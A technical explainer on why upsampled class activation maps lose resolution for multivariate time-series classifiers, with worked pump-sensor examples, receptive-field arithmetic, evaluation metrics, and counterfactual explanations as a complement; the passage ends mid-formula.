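# Resolution loss in upsampled class activation maps, and counterfactual explanations as a remedy

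## What class activation maps and counterfactual explanations are

A class activation map (CAM) shows which parts of an input a convolutional neural network relied on to classify it. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have led the network to classify it differently. People use both to find out which number in a table of measurements decided the label the network gave it, such as "fault". Each row of the table is for one thing measured, and each column is for one time step.

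Each measured variable is a feature, each time step is a period, and the value of one feature in one period is an entry. The invented table below shows two readings from a pump over six hours, both given as the amount above the normal running level.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vibration (mm/s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

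The temperature of 12 in period 3 and the vibration of 6 in period 4 are unusual. Suppose a network labels this table "fault". Did the temperature or the vibration lead to that label?

### What the network does with the table

A convolutional network slides filters, which are short blocks of weights, along its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the entries underneath them and adds up the products. It usually then adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example, a filter with three weights of one third each, which produces a moving average. On the temperature row alone, this filter gives 6, 6, 6, 2, so the single reading of 12 has spread into three outputs. In a real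 network, training sets the weights because the useful ones differ between datasets.

The row of outputs from one filter is called a feature map, and each position on it is a map cell. Despite its name, a feature map is not a map of one feature. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, which are called its channels.

Six periods went into the moving average and four values came out, because a filter of length three fits in only four places. Over many layers this shrinkage adds up. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, works out that ten layers of 5 × 5 filters cut a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200, a loss of 30% of its area. The usual cure is padding, which means adding zeros at both ends of the input. Sometimes, though, the designer wants a smaller output, because the full-size data are unwieldy. Then the filter can move by more than one position at a time, and the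 size of its step is the stride. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the rule that covers all of these cases. For an input of length *i*, a filter of length *k*, *p* zeros at each end and a stride of *s*, the output length is

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the pump, *i* = 6 and *k* = 3. One zero at each end and a stride of 1 give six outputs, as many as there are periods. A stride of 2 gives three, and the moving average of the temperature row becomes 2, 6, 2.

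Pooling also shrinks the data. It slides a window along a feature map and keeps only the average or largest value in each window, so a three-period window that moves three periods at a time leaves a third of the length. Global average pooling is the extreme case, where the window spans the whole feature map and leaves a single number.

With several features, a standard filter covers all of them at once. For the pump table, the filter has six weights, one for each combination of three periods and two features. If every weight is one third, the input is padded with one zero at each end, and the stride is 2, the feature map is 2, 8, 4. The 8 comes from periods 2 to 4, where the temperatures sum to 18 and the vibrations to 6, and a third of 24 is 8. The 8 alone isn't enough to recover the 18 and the 6.

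### From a class score to a map

The network also has a second filter, with one third on each temperature entry and zero on each vibration entry. Its feature map is 2, 6, 2. Global average pooling reduces the two feature maps to their averages, 14/3 and 10/3. For each class, the last layer multiplies these averages by that class's weights and adds the results. With weights of 2 and −1, the score for "fault" is 28/3 − 10/3 = 6. A real network would compare the scores of all the classes by using the softmax function to turn them into probabilities. In this example, the score for "normal" is fixed at 4 to keep the arithmetic short, so any table with a "fault" score above 4 is classified as a "fault".

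The CAM comes from doing the same sum in a different order. Write $A_k(i)$ for the value of feature map *k* at map cell *i*, $w_k^c$ for the weight that links feature map *k* to class *c*, and *Z* for the number of map cells. Then the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i A_k(i) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i)$$

The weights do not depend on the position, so the two sums can swap places. The inner sum on the right has one value for each map cell, and that is the class activation map:

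$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(i) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i)$$

For the pump, twice (2, 8, 4) minus (2, 6, 2) is (2, 10, 6). The average of these numbers is 6, which is again the class score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). They write the pooled value as a sum instead of an average, which multiplies every cell by the same factor. They also set the constant term of the last layer to zero, reasoning that it hardly affects accuracy.

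For a network of this kind, the CAM gives each cell's exact contribution to the class score. But each cell of the pump's map blends up to six entries, and the CAM doesn't separate their contributions. In the cell worth 10, for example, the temperature spike and the vibration spike contribute 4 each.

Each map also shows the evidence for only one class. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) notes that the weights usually come from the winning class, so when the network is wrong, the map shows the evidence for the wrong answer. The map can mislead even when the network is right. The decision depends on which score is higher, so a cell that adds as much to "normal" as to "fault" doesn't affect it, however bright the cell looks on the map for "fault". *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review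 of 57 papers on CAM methods, describes a method called Finer-CAM that addresses this problem by explaining why a class scored higher than a similar one.

### Grad-CAM

The derivation above needs global average pooling followed directly by a single layer of weights. Many networks have several layers after the last convolution, and in those there is no single $w_k^c$ to read off. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced that weight with a gradient, meaning the rate at which the class score rises when the value of a map cell rises. They average the gradient over all the cells of a feature map and use the result as the weight of that feature map. For a series, with a single index for position, the formulas are

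$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}, \qquad L_c(i) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(i)\Big)$$

When the network does have global average pooling and one final layer, each gradient is $w_k^c / Z$, and so is their average. Grad-CAM then gives the CAM divided by *Z*, with negative cells set to zero. The pump's map would be (2/3, 10/3, 2), a third of the CAM's values. *Grad-CAM* treats its weights and the CAM weights as equal in the main text, but as equal up to a constant factor in the appendix. Rescaling the map for display removes this difference.

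With more layers in between, this agreement no longer holds. The gradient is a local slope, accurate for small changes to this input, and the cells may no longer average to the class score.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class, reasoning that negative cells in a photograph probably belong to other objects. Without the ReLU, their error at locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from about 60% to 75%. Their reasoning is weaker for a time series with two classes, where a negative cell is evidence for the other class and may be what the person asking for an explanation wants to see.

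### Stretching the map to the size of the input

The pump's map has three cells and its table has six periods, so software stretches the map to lay it over the table. This is called upsampling. The software can copy each value into the nearest periods (nearest-neighbour interpolation) or draw straight lines between the values (linear interpolation). The linear row below places each value midway between the two periods it covers, as is common, and repeats the end values at the edges.

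| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Linear | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The linear version contains no more evidence than the three values it was stretched from, although its six different values and clear peak make it look more informative. The peak is at period 4, which happens to be where the vibration spike is. But every table that produced the map 2, 10, 6 would get the same peak in the same place, including one with no vibration, and the filter position behind the 10 was centred on period 3. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, makes the same point about networks that label every pixel of an image, saying that interpolation "can only work on existing information".

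Maps for images are stretched in the same way, but in two dimensions. Zhou and colleagues computed theirs on grids of 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 cells and stretched them over whole photographs. This is often good enough for finding a dog in a photograph.

### How the method reached time series

Zhou and colleagues noticed that global average pooling, an existing technique, lets a network trained only on whole-image labels also locate the object. Their best network located objects nearly as well as an earlier one trained with object locations (37.1% error against 34.2%). Grad-CAM followed within a year. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) then applied CAM to time series.

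Their setting was favourable for class activation maps. Their main network had no local pooling and a stride of 1 throughout, so the map was as long as the series, and they mention upsampling only as a remedy for networks where the lengths differ. Each of their 44 datasets also had a single feature, so there was no need to identify which feature mattered. Even so, each map cell drew on 14 neighbouring periods, based on their filter lengths of 8, 5 and 3.

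Ismail Fawaz and colleagues later made such maps for GunPoint, a dataset that tracks an actor's hand as the actor either draws a replica gun or points a finger. The maps were high where the hand position changed fast and close to zero where it barely changed, a sensible result that is easy to check by eye.

The problem is worse when the data have several features. In *dCAM*, Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022) computed ordinary CAMs for badminton strokes recorded with several sensors. The map for a smash marked the same window of time for every sensor, so it showed when the distinguishing movement happened but not which aspect of the movement distinguished a smash from a clear (a high, deep shot).

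### The counterfactual question

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that the classifier assigns to a different class. For example, if a bank refused a loan but would have approved it had the applicant had 2,000 more in savings, the counterfactual is the same application with the extra savings. When a counterfactual serves as an explanation, the change should be small. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition that requires the smallest change to the feature values that produces a chosen prediction. It also distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial attacks, which fool the network with changes too small for a person to see. A counterfactual should look like data that could really occur.

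The change applies to the entries themselves, so it involves no map or stretching. In the pump example, lowering the temperature in period 3 from 12 to 3, in line with its neighbours, reduces the score from 6 to 5. Lowering it to 0 reduces the score to about 4.7. The label is still "fault" in both cases. With the temperature back at 12, lowering the vibration in period 4 from 6 to 1 reduces the score to about 3.8 and changes the label to "normal". Vibration has more effect because its entry falls under two of the three filter positions, the temperature entry falls under only one, and the final weights also favour vibration, none of which the map showed.

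A CAM shows where the evidence for a class lay, whereas a counterfactual shows what would have changed the decision, so a counterfactual is not simply a sharper CAM. Suppose a table contains two separate vibration spikes, each enough by itself for the label "fault". A map could mark both, but removing only one would not change the label, so a counterfactual would have to alter both. Another table might be labelled "normal" because nothing in it is unusual. The evidence for "normal" then has no particular location, but there is still a smallest change that would turn the table into a "fault", perhaps a rise in vibration during a quiet hour.

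A counterfactual also depends on how the size of a change is measured. The pump example compared a change in degrees with a change in millimetres per second. The network doesn't determine how many degrees are equivalent to one millimetre per second, so whoever computes the counterfactual has to choose.

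## Working out the finest detail a map can show

The pump's map had three cells for six periods, so it was obviously coarse. Finding the limit on detail in a larger network's map takes some arithmetic. The arithmetic uses only the layer settings, so anyone can do it before training the network.

The example from here on is a table of 48 periods by 10 features (480 entries), such as half-hourly readings from ten sensors over a day. The network has three convolutional layers, and the map comes from the last. Every layer has 3 × 3 filters (three periods by three features), a stride of 2 in both directions, and one line of zero padding on each side.

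### From layer settings to grid and receptive field

The output-length rule in the previous section, applied to each axis, gives the size of the grid. With a filter length of 3, padding of 1 and a stride of 2, the rule halves the length and rounds up. The 48 periods become 24, then 12, then 6, and the 10 features become 5, then 3, then 2. The map therefore has 12 cells for 480 entries, or one for every 40.

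The next thing to find is which entries can affect a given cell. This set of entries is the cell's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its length along one axis for a network of *L* layers with filter lengths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by $k_l - 1$ positions in that layer's input, and each of these positions adds a number of periods equal to the product of the earlier layers' strides. In the example, the receptive field is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 periods.

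| After layer | Grid (periods × features) | Periods between neighbouring cells | Length of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 × 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 × 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 × 2 | 8 | 15 |

The field's position depends on the total stride *S*, which is the product of the layers' strides, and the total padding $P = \sum_l p_l \prod_{i<l} s_i$, which weights each layer's padding by the product of the strides before it. In the example, *S* is 8 and *P* is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Counting from 1, column *j* of the map depends on periods $(j-1)S - P + 1$ to $(j-1)S - P + r$. In the example, these are periods $8j - 14$ to $8j$, excluding any before the start of the series.

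| Map column | Periods that can affect it | Centre of the field | Periods it covers when stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 2–16 | 9 | 9–16 |
| 3 | 10–24 | 17 | 17–24 |
| 4 | 18–32 | 25 | 25–32 |
| 5 | 26–40 | 33 | 33–40 |
| 6 | 34–48 | 41 | 41–48 |

The field is also 15 long on the feature axis, so each cell reaches nearly all of the 10 features. The upper row of cells is centred on feature 1 and reaches features 1 to 8, and the lower row is centred on feature 9 and reaches features 2 to 10. A cell away from the start of the series therefore depends on 120 or 135 entries, while the stretched map shows its value over 40.

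The same arithmetic covers most other layers. Pooling counts as a convolution with the same window and stride, and a step that treats each value separately, such as ReLU, counts as a filter of length 1. Where a network splits into branches and joins them again, as residual networks do, the receptive field is the longest among the branches. According to the article, the branches must also have the same total stride and the same centres, or the cells will not line up with one region of the input. If a block averages a whole feature map partway through the network and feeds the result back in, the receptive field of every later cell is the entire input. If the layer settings are in doubt, a quick test is to change one input entry and see which cells change.

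Image classifiers usually have a finer grid than the example, but the grid covers a much larger image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) gives 7 × 7 and 14 × 14 as the typical grid sizes for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 1,024 or 256 pixels.

### What stretching does to a single active cell

Suppose that one cell in column 3 has the value 1 and the other eleven are zero. Linear interpolation turns this cell into a slope up and a slope down. Along the period axis the upward slope has these values:

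| Period | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Periods 21 to 28 repeat the values in reverse. The peak is 8 periods wide at half height (periods 17 to 24), and it would have the same shape whether one reading or twenty caused it. The same happens across features. If the cell is in the upper row, features 1 to 3 get the full values above, and the values then fall to zero at feature 8.

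Raising the threshold narrows the highlighted region but doesn't show more precisely which periods mattered. Keeping only values above 0.9 leaves periods 20 and 21, because that is where the software places the middle of column 3. The cell depends on periods 10 to 24, so a spike in period 11 could have produced the same map, although period 11 lies outside the part of the peak above half height.

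In two dimensions, interpolation also adds shapes that were not in the original map. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, found crosses and diamonds in stretched maps of photographs and traced them to bilinear interpolation, the two-dimensional version of linear interpolation.

### Why no threshold or weighting brings the entry back

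Write **c** for the 12 cell values and **m** for the 480 values of the stretched map. Whatever the method of interpolation, as long as it is linear, the two are related by a fixed matrix *U* with 480 rows and 12 columns. The cell values in turn come from the feature maps. If *A* has one row per cell and one column per channel, and **w** holds the channel weights, then

$$\mathbf{m} = U\mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{c} = A\mathbf{w}$$

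Any two tables with the same **c** have the same **m**, so thresholding **m** gives the same result for both. Different channel weights change **c** and can move brightness from one cell to another, but the map is still 12 numbers multiplied by the same *U*. Every possible map is therefore a mixture of the same 12 blurred rectangles. The ReLU in Grad-CAM doesn't change this, because it also acts on the 12 numbers.

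Tables that share a map are easy to find. Features 9 and 10 both enter the example network through a single filter position in the first layer, the last one on the feature axis. If that layer's filters give equal weight to their second and third features, moving a spike from feature 9 to feature 10 leaves every cell of every feature map unchanged. Trained filters will rarely have such equal weights, but different tables can still share a map. The cell values respond almost linearly to small changes in the table, so with 480 entries to adjust and 12 values to keep fixed, there are at least 468 independent ways to alter the table without changing the map.

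The network itself may still retain information about the entry. With 64 channels, the last layer has 768 values, more than the table has entries, and one channel may respond to early spikes while another responds to late ones. The classifier can use that difference, but the map discards it by adding the channels together.

### Three separate losses

So far this report has attributed most of the lost detail to the coarse grid, but a map can lose detail in two other ways, and they need different remedies. The table below compares four networks on the same 48 × 10 input, each with three layers of filters three periods long.

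| Filters | Stride | Map (periods × features) | Entries that can affect one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features wide | 2 | 6 × 2 | up to 135 |
| Three features wide | 1 | 48 × 10 | up to 49 |
| All ten features wide | 2 | 6 × 1 | up to 150 |
| All ten features wide | 1 | 48 × 1 | up to 70 |

Setting the stride to 1 removes the coarse grid, so the map in the second row of the table has one cell per entry and needs no stretching. But each cell blends 7 periods and 7 features, so a single spike can light up a 7 × 7 block, and a cell can be bright because of a neighbouring entry. This loss comes from the wide receptive field and grows with every layer. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a residual network with no downsampling on images of 32 × 32 pixels. Its receptive field was 74 × 74, so in principle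 a cell could depend on any pixel in the image, even though the map had one cell per pixel.

The remaining loss is the mixing of features, which is why the badminton maps marked the same window for every sensor. Boniol and colleagues trace it to the first layer of a one-dimensional network, where each filter spans all the features and slides only along time. The resulting map has no feature axis, but software can still stretch it into a picture with ten rows. Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2021) do this in *XCM* and note that the stretching only copies the values across the features. Their map was as long as the series, so the timing was unaffected. A reader who sees ten identical rows will probably guess what has happened, but one who sees only the temperature row may take it as evidence about temperature.

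Filters that span three features avoid this complete loss, but their output depends on the order of the rows in the table. In the stride-2 example, feature 1 affects only the upper row of cells and feature 10 only the lower. If the sensors had been listed in a different order, the same readings would have reached different cells. Unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph, neighbouring rows in a table of sensors may have nothing in common. A later section covers networks that avoid downsampling and keep the features apart.

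### How much of the receptive field matters

The receptive field calculated above is the largest region that could affect a cell. Entries near its edge may have very little influence, and a wide field might do no harm if the influence were concentrated enough in the middle.

Luo and colleagues studied this by measuring how much one output value changes when each input pixel changes slightly. They call the region with a noticeable influence the effective receptive field. Their reasoning starts from a stack of stride-1 layers with equal weights. A pixel in the middle can reach the output along many routes through the layers, and a pixel at the edge along only one. With filters of length 2, the number of routes follows the binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as the layers multiply. For *n* layers with filters of length *k*, the standard deviation of this curve is

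$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The full field grows in proportion to the number of layers, *n*, but the width of the bell curve grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Thirty layers with filters of length 3 have a field of 61 positions, but the bell curve's standard deviation is only about 4.5 positions. In simulations, the width grew roughly as $n^{0.56}$, close to the predicted $n^{0.5}$.

This helps the map, but the bell curve is still wide compared with a cell. In one of Luo and colleagues' networks, which labels every part of a street scene, the full field was 505 pixels across. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and nearly 150 after it. The cells were 16 pixels apart, so after training the region that noticeably affected one cell was about nine cells wide. Kim and colleagues found much the same in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier whose cells were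 also 16 pixels apart. They averaged the gradients over many images and fitted a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, which makes it about 75 pixels wide at half height. Linear interpolation draws a single active cell only 16 pixels wide at half height, about a fifth of the curve's width.

Kim and colleagues therefore proposed stretching the map by placing a bell curve of the measured width on every cell. The result is blurrier, and they say it isn't meant to raise the resolution. When they kept only the half of each image that the map ranked highest, the classifier's confidence fell by 40% on average, against 48% for Grad-CAM. They had also changed how the channels are weighted, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the wider curve.

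The bell curve is less help in a network as shallow as the example. If all the weights are equal, the number of routes from each of the 15 periods to a cell is

1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1

The middle period has one route and its two neighbours have three each. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in images, where it produces a checkerboard, and explains that it arises when the filter is longer than the stride. Weighted by these counts, the positions of the periods have a standard deviation of 3.7 periods, so an effective field extending two standard deviations to either side covers the whole receptive field. In a small network with strides, 15 periods is therefore a fair description, not just a worst case.

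*Shallow may be better* (2026), which calculates receptive fields for a network that measures fluid flow, also notes that the calculated field is an upper bound and that the effective field depends on the learned weights and the training data. A field averaged over many inputs is also of limited use for explaining one decision. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) argues that neither kind of field identifies the pixels that determined a cell's value for a particular input.

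In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) studied single images. For each cell of a 7 × 7 grid, they altered the image step by step until the cell's activations shrank towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a 101-layer network given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a local part such as an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background. In the deeper of their face-recognition networks, cells along the top of the grid depended mainly on the middle of the face, so the map would show the wrong location as well as being imprecise. They illustrate these results with only one bear and one face in profile, which is enough to show that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

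Stretching a map assumes that each cell describes the part of the input beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this assumption is safer for networks that label every pixel, because they are trained with a label for each position and so their cells learn to describe what lies under them. An ordinary classifier is trained with one label for the whole input, so nothing in its training encourages a cell to describe only the part beneath it.

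### How padding moves the map

In the example, column 3's receptive field is centred on period 17, but the stretched map peaks between periods 20 and 21. The pump's map had a smaller error of the same kind. Neither error depends on what the network learned.

The cause is a stride of 2 applied to an even number of positions. A filter of length 3 starts on the zero before period 1 and moves two periods at a time, so its last position covers periods 46 to 48 and the zero after period 48 is never used. This shifts the cells towards the start of the series, and each further layer adds to the shift because 24 and 12 are also even. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) describes this as a one-pixel shift that occurs whenever a stride-2 layer is applied to an even-sized map and is amplified as more layers follow. In the example, the middle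 of the grid is half a period early after the first layer, 1.5 periods early after the second and 3.5 after the third. Ordinary interpolation assumes that the cells are spread evenly over the 48 periods, so it draws every column 3.5 periods too late.

Many programs offer another option, often named "align corners", which places the first and last cells on the first and last periods. It is worse for this network because, although it places column 1 correctly, it places column 6 on period 48, seven periods after the centre of its field. The simplest fix is to use neither option, place the six values on periods 1, 9, 17, 25, 33 and 41, and interpolate between them. This puts the peaks in the right place but does not make them narrower.

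Alsallakh and colleagues work out which input sizes avoid the problem. With *d* layers of this kind, the length must be one more than a multiple of $2^d$, so with three layers a series of 49 periods meets the condition but one of 48 doesn't. A series of 49 gives seven cells centred on periods 1, 9 and so on up to 49, and the "align corners" option then draws each cell in its correct position. The usual image size, 224 × 224, doesn't meet the condition either, and *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) reports that the filters of a standard pre-trained ResNet-18 become lopsided mainly at the layers with strides. When Alsallakh and colleagues enlarged the images to 225 × 225 by adding a line of constant pixels and retrained five classifiers, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five.

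Uneven padding also changes how much each entry counts. In the example, an event in the morning, in periods 2 to 8, can affect two columns of the map, but the same event late in the day, in periods 42 to 48, can affect only one. Padding can even create patterns where the input has none. Alsallakh and colleagues fed a traffic-light detector an image of zeros and found lines across its feature maps. A clearly visible traffic light that fell on one of these lines got a detection score of 7%, and moving the image slightly up or down restored a high score. The same all-zeros test works for a table. If the resulting map isn't flat, part of the brightness in every other map comes from position alone.

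### How large a target has to be

These calculations say how coarse a map is. A person with a particular question usually wants to know whether it is too coarse for that question. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, offer a rule for this. If the target, meaning the region that holds the evidence, covers a share ρ of the input, then on a grid of *H* × *W* cells it occupies

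$$n = \rho H W$$

cells. Their rule is that *n* should be at least about four. Below that, they expect the highest point of the map to miss the target in a substantial share of cases, whatever the channel weights.

Linear interpolation between two cell centres never rises above the higher of their two values, so the highest point of the stretched map is always at a cell centre. The peak can therefore fall inside the target only if the target contains a centre. A target less than one cell long in some direction may lie between two centres, and then no set of weights can put the peak on it. If every position is equally likely, a rectangle with both sides shorter than a cell has probability *n* of containing a centre.

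Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ask for two cells in each direction, or 2 × 2 = 4 cells in area, because a stretch of two cells always contains a centre. A stretch of one cell always contains a centre too, but a target two cells wide in each direction also contains a whole cell, however the grid falls. A square target of between one and four cells can always receive the peak, but the bright block around the peak may spill over the target's edges. From four cells upwards, at least one block can lie entirely inside. On this reading, four cells is a sensible standard for a map that people will look at, and below one cell even the peak is unreliable. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call their argument geometric and not a theorem. In their experiments, which the section on sharpening existing networks describes, the change came at between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

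The target's shape matters as well as its area. A target half a cell high and eight cells long also has *n* = 4, but it can lie between two rows of cell centres without touching any, so it is safer to check height and length separately. Even a target that covers enough cells may not be resolved. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe the count as an upper bound on what a map can resolve, and it does not account for the wide receptive field or for cells drawn in the wrong place.

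Four cells, two in each direction, cover about 8% of a photograph with a 7 × 7 map and about 2% with a 14 × 14 map. A dog usually fills that much of the picture, but a small tumour often doesn't. In the example, the grid is only two cells high, so four cells span 16 periods and all 10 features, or 160 entries. The smallest event this map can show reliably therefore lasts a third of the day and involves every sensor.

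A single entry has ρ = 1/480, so it occupies 12/480 = 0.025 cells, an eighth of a cell along the period axis and a fifth along the feature axis. That is 160 times too small for the rule. With linear interpolation, and leaving aside exact ties between cells, the peak can fall only in periods 1–4, 12, 13, 20, 21, 28, 29, 36, 37 and 45–48, and only on features 1–3 and 8–10. No choice of weights can put it on the other 384 entries, which make up 80% of the table. Even among the remaining 96, the peak never falls on just one entry, because features 1 to 3 always have identical values in the stretched map, and so do features 8 to 10.

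## Testing whether a map finds the right feature and period

The layer settings determine the finest detail a map can show, but a map with small enough cells can still highlight the wrong entries. Testing for this requires inputs where the entries that matter are already known. They rarely are in recorded data, so most testers make artificial series and plant a signal in entries they choose.

### Planting a signal and scoring the overlap

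The tester generates background series, such as random noise, and adds a signal to a few entries of each one, using a different signal for each class. A table of ones and zeros, called the mask, records which entries received the signal. The tester then trains the classifier until it is accurate on new series, draws a map for each test series and compares the map with the mask. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that generates such series, keeps the masks and computes the usual scores.

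For the pump network from the first section, suppose someone adds a rise in vibration to periods 3 and 4 and leaves the temperature unchanged.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vibration (mm/s) | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Map, the same for both features | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The map has the same three cells as before (2, 10, 6), although this table has no temperature spike. Write *A* for the set of planted entries and *B* for the set of entries that the map highlights above some cut-off. The three common overlap scores are

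$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where IoU stands for intersection-over-union. With a cut-off of 10, the map highlights four entries, two of them planted, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and IoU is 0.5. With a cut-off of 6 it highlights eight entries, and precision and IoU fall to 0.25. A tester who scored only the periods would get a precision of 1 at the higher cut-off and would miss the mistake about temperature.

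Because the result depends on the cut-off, many testers try every cut-off, plot precision against recall and report the area under the curve. A random map gets an area about equal to the share of entries that hold the signal, which is 2/12 here but would be 1/480 for a single entry in the 48 × 10 table. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) therefore subtract this share from the area and divide by one minus the share, so a random map scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1 (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*).

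The pointing game is a simpler test that checks only whether the map's highest value falls on a planted entry. In the pump example, four entries tie for the highest value, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. Relevance mass accuracy avoids cut-offs by measuring the share of the map's total value that falls on planted entries. In the pump map, that share is 20 of 72, or 28%.

A coarse map limits how high these scores can be. If a tester plants single entries at random in the 48 × 10 example, the peak of the stretched map can include the planted entry at most 20% of the time. Even when it does, precision is at most one third, because the peak always covers at least three features. A low score may reflect only the network's layer settings, so the tester should calculate the maximum possible scores before attributing a low one to how the map weights its channels.

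### Deleting and inserting entries

Recorded data have no mask, but a tester can still check whether the classifier reacts to the entries the map ranks highest. A deletion curve shows the class score as the tester removes entries, starting with the highest-ranked. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from a blank table and puts the entries back in the same order. If the map ranks the entries well, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

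The four brightest entries in the pump map are tied, so either feature could be removed first. The table below shows the "fault" score for both orders, taking period 3 before period 4 and using zero as the blank value.

| Order | Start | 1 entry | 2 entries | 3 entries | 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, vibration first | 6 | 5 | 2.33 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Deletion, temperature first | 6 | 5.67 | 5 | 4 | 1.33 |
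| Insertion, vibration first | 0 | 1 | 3.67 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Insertion, temperature first | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 | 4.67 |

The average score over the four deletions is 2.67 with vibration first and 4 with temperature first. A map that separated the two features could have produced the better curve every time.

The result also depends on the value used to blank out entries. Zero is the pump's normal running level, but in other data zero may never occur, and the classifier's score may then change because the table looks unusual rather than because evidence was removed. Common alternatives are random noise or a blend of the neighbouring values. Many testers also repeat the deletion starting with the lowest-ranked entries and report the gap between the two curves.

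Deletion curves measure faithfulness to the classifier, while overlap with a mask measures localisation. Baer and colleagues compared the two measures on eight artificial datasets, each with one feature and 150 periods. They trained two kinds of convolutional network and applied three attribution methods, all of which score the input directly. The rank correlation between the overlap score and the deletion score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and the class. The overlap score was better for the class with the longer or larger signal in seven of the eight datasets, and the deletion score was better for the other class in six. A good deletion curve is therefore poor evidence that a map has found the right period, and an average over classes can hide the fact that a map works for only one of them.

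### Evidence available and evidence used

A mask records where the tester put the signal, but the network may have used something else. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the evidence available to a model from the evidence it uses. They argue that an explanation should describe how the model reaches its output, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern.

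Baer describes the usual assumption that an accurate classifier probably relies on the planted signal if nothing else separates the classes. But planting a signal can also change the rest of the series. For example, software often rescales every series to the same variance. If it does so after the planting, a large spike shrinks all the other values in its series, and the network could recognise the class from the periods outside the spike. A map that highlighted those periods would score zero even though it was correct.

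Even without such traces, the network may need only part of the signal. If the signal raises ten periods in a row, the network may identify it from the jump at the start alone. A map that marks only the jump would then describe the network accurately, but have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Baer and colleagues suspect something like this in their results, where the methods scored poorly on raised stretches and seemed to respond to the points of change. Low recall is therefore weak evidence against a map, while low precision is stronger evidence if the tester has ruled out traces outside the mask. Planting the signal in a single entry ensures that the network can't use only part of it.

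Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get closer to what the network used by removing parts of the input and running the classifier again. They start with computer-generated pictures of birds, reduce each one to a silhouette and turn its outline into a series of distances from the centre. To measure how much the wings matter, they delete them from the picture, trace the new outline and record the change in the classifier's output:

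$$g_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_j)$$

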